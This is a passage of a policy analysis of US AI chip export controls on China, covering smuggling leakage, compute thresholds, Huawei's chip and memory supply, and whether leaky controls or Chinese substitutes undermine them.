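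A rival could also rent a pooled cluster abroad without smuggling anything. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, and some Asian data centres are already looking for American customers instead (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

### Keeping everyone below a fixed limit

A leakage rate of 1% would be far lower than any in the historical cases. But the world stock at the end of 2025 was 22 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of that is 220,000, nearly three times the size of Horinger. Computing capacity has grown about 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, 1% of the stock at the end of 2026 would be about 570,000, or half of Colossus 2.

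The percentage of chips that leak is a poor guide to whether a fixed limit has held, because the limit applies to each actor separately. Controls have failed badly if 1% of the world's chips reach one hidden project, but they have probably succeeded if the same 1% is spread among a million people with a fraction of a chip each.

Some proposals set no hardware limit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence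 by capability, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

To work out how much leakage would defeat such a ban, officials would have to estimate how much computing it takes to build a system like that. The estimate would be uncertain, and it would fall as researchers found more efficient methods, so a leak that was harmless when the ban began might be harmful five years later.

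An earlier Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), does contain numbers. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214*, it covers sites above 20 megawatts that either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid or immersion cooling. The bill limits construction, not possession of chips, but its threshold gives a sense of scale, as does the level at which the November 2026 rule treats computing for Chinese companies as "significant".

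| Possible limit | H100-equivalents | Share of 22 million | Groups that a 1% leak could bring up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant" computing under the November 2026 rule | About 760 | 0.003% | About 290 |
| A 20-megawatt site with Huawei's 2025 chips | About 9,500 | 0.04% | About 23 |
| A 20-megawatt site with the Supermicro mix of Nvidia chips | Up to 28,000 | 0.13% | About 8 |

The two 20-megawatt rows differ threefold because Nvidia's newer chips do more computation per watt. A power limit therefore allows more computation every time a more efficient chip comes out, unless somebody revises the limit.

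A treaty could limit the computation in a training run instead of the hardware, for example by banning runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's 2024 AI Act presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At a third of that speed, 220,000 H100-equivalents working together would pass the limit in about 19 hours. A group with only 760 would need less than eight months, and a site that small is easy to hide.

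Large sites are easier to find, but they are hard to measure from outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat they could remove. They ruled out one zone because most of its buildings had few cooling towers. They looked for blurred fan blades and water vapour to tell which of the other buildings were running, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their 90% interval was 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector could use such an estimate to show that a site is large, but not that it is under a limit of 80,000 H100-equivalents.

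An agreement that binds everyone would have some advantages over an export control, because the chipmakers and their governments would all have a reason to enforce it, and location checks could cover every large buyer instead of a few suspicious ones. Existing chips would be the hardest to control. Most of them are in legal data centres whose owners would have to declare them, and even a 1% error in the declarations would leave enough chips hidden for a large project. The agreement would need to stop almost all large clusters from escaping, while accepting that some small ones will.

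### How much Huawei can supply

Stopping chip smuggling matters more when a country makes fewer chips itself. Smuggled chips add little if it makes plenty, but may be most of its supply if it makes almost none. China is somewhere in between.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output should equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. At that rate, Huawei would need nine months to match the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

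Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If this is right, the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled equal roughly two to four years of Huawei's output at that rate, and catching smugglers matters much more than Epoch AI's figures imply.

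Some of the chips counted as China's domestic supply also depend on leakage. China makes little of the fast memory that AI chips need, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Investigators who took apart Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix alongside TSMC processors. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much of it still depends on foreign memory.

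| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that is probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100 and a 950 about half, so the chips with foreign memory provide roughly 42% of Huawei's computing power this year. Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. Epoch AI expects that without the stockpile or smuggled memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Seizing smuggled memory therefore reduces output that appears in the statistics as Chinese production.

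More memory would help Huawei only up to a point. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China made itself, Huawei's output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, because by then its weaker processors would hold it back. Without EUV machines, Huawei has to use processes that fit about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's.

Huawei's Horinger data centre had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation by August 2026, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has 11% of all the 910Cs ever sold. It is about 7% as large as Colossus 2 and two years behind the largest AI data centres, since it is roughly the size of the world's largest in August 2024. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when the largest data centre may have around 3.7 million.

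Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's own list gives a larger figure, 130,000, for an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in January 2026. It is unclear which is right, but 130,000 would be only 12% of Colossus 2.

Huawei can decide where its chips go, so their computing power is easier to pool than that of smuggled chips. If the goal is to prevent a frontier cluster, an Ascend chip may therefore matter more than its H100-equivalent suggests, and a scattered Nvidia chip may matter less. Huawei's chips need more power for the same computing. Horinger draws about two kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about three times as much as the servers in the Supermicro case, but China has abundant electricity.

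Stopping smugglers is likely to become more valuable over the next two years. Huawei's output is growing, which by itself would make a fixed number of smuggled chips less important. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and Epoch AI expects each one to match about 17.5 of Huawei's best on paper in 2027. Smugglers would then need to move far fewer chips to deliver the same computing power.

### Whether a leaky control is worth having

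The simplest argument for keeping a leaky control is that most of the denied chips never arrive. On the 15% assumption, China ended 2025 with about 1.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.3 million, even with smuggling. Parrack puts America's advantage in AI computing at about nine to one. The United States can use it to run more AI workers in its economy and armed forces, as well as to do research. China still wants more chips than it can get. Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

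Sceptics can reply that the United States has gained surprisingly little from this advantage. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American labs have about seven times China's computing but lead by only six to nine months. At a nine-month doubling time, a sevenfold advantage equals a lead of about two years, so Chinese labs have made up most of the difference in other ways. Parrack lists some of them, including stealing models or secrets and training on the outputs of American models. Chip controls do not address these. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that adaptation can offset a shortage, while American companies pay for compliance and may lose customers to foreign rivals.

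The sceptics are right that chip controls cannot hold back Chinese models by themselves, but the gap between models doesn't capture all the effects of a shortage. A lab that copies a rival's model still needs chips to run it for millions of users, and there the sevenfold difference applies almost in full. A control that leaks a third is therefore clearly better than none for limiting Chinese AI at scale. It would delay a single Chinese lab from building a particular dangerous model by a few months at best.

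Legal sales can also outweigh whatever enforcement achieves. If the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in a year, that would be more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the sale would be about four and a half times the median smuggling estimate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path between bargaining the controls away and enforcing them firmly the most likely outcome. On that path, the number of licences could easily matter more than the number of smugglers caught.

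### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

A more serious objection is that controls push the rival to develop substitutes. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Its engineers then fix Huawei's software, and its purchases help fund Huawei's next chip. After several years, the United States might have lost both the sales and its control over China's chip supply.

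There is some evidence that Chinese chips are replacing imported ones. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it no longer needs imported chips for frontier-scale pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Meituan reportedly trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test that claim. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Investors seem convinced too, since the Chinese chip designer Cambricon is worth more than a trillion yuan.

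The Meituan claim is plausible, and a trillion-parameter model is a serious achievement on that hardware, but it doesn't put Meituan near the largest American training runs. If its chips were as good as Huawei's 910C, the cluster had about 38,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 4% of Colossus 2. Using Huawei's chips delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

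The amounts also weaken the objection for now. Fifteen percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, four times what Huawei will make that year. Even if Huawei would have sold nothing without the controls, which is very unlikely, its chips would have replaced only a quarter of what China lost. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand can't do much to raise its production this year. Its production is limited by memory and chip-making machinery, which other export controls restrict. If the American government relaxed the controls on chips but kept those on machinery, it would probably not slow Huawei much, and relaxing both would certainly help Huawei.

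Beijing might also have pursued substitutes without the controls. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 after Washington had allowed them again, which is hard to explain if Chinese officials only wanted chips. SemiAnalysis thinks Beijing plans for the long term and knows it has to secure its own supply. The controls probably made this policy more urgent and gave reluctant companies a reason to follow it. The main uncertainty in the whole argument is how much the controls sped it up, and that won't be clear before about 2030, when Huawei plans to stack the layers of its processors to get round its manufacturing limits.

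The objections that chip controls leak and that they push China towards its own chips partly offset each other. A smuggled Nvidia chip keeps a Chinese customer using Nvidia's software and takes an order away from Huawei or its competitors. Tighter controls would cut China's computing more today but push its companies harder towards Chinese chips. Anyone who thinks the controls are useless because they leak should therefore worry less about substitution. Smuggled memory is the exception, because it both adds to China's computing and helps Huawei.

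AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would allow sales only of chips no better than the best that China can make in commercial quantities, and would limit the number sold. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers without passing on each new American improvement. Under that rule today, Nvidia could sell chips roughly as good as Huawei's 910C, but not the H200. The proposal would do little to discourage smuggling, though, because the newest chips, which Chinese buyers most want to smuggle, would stay banned.
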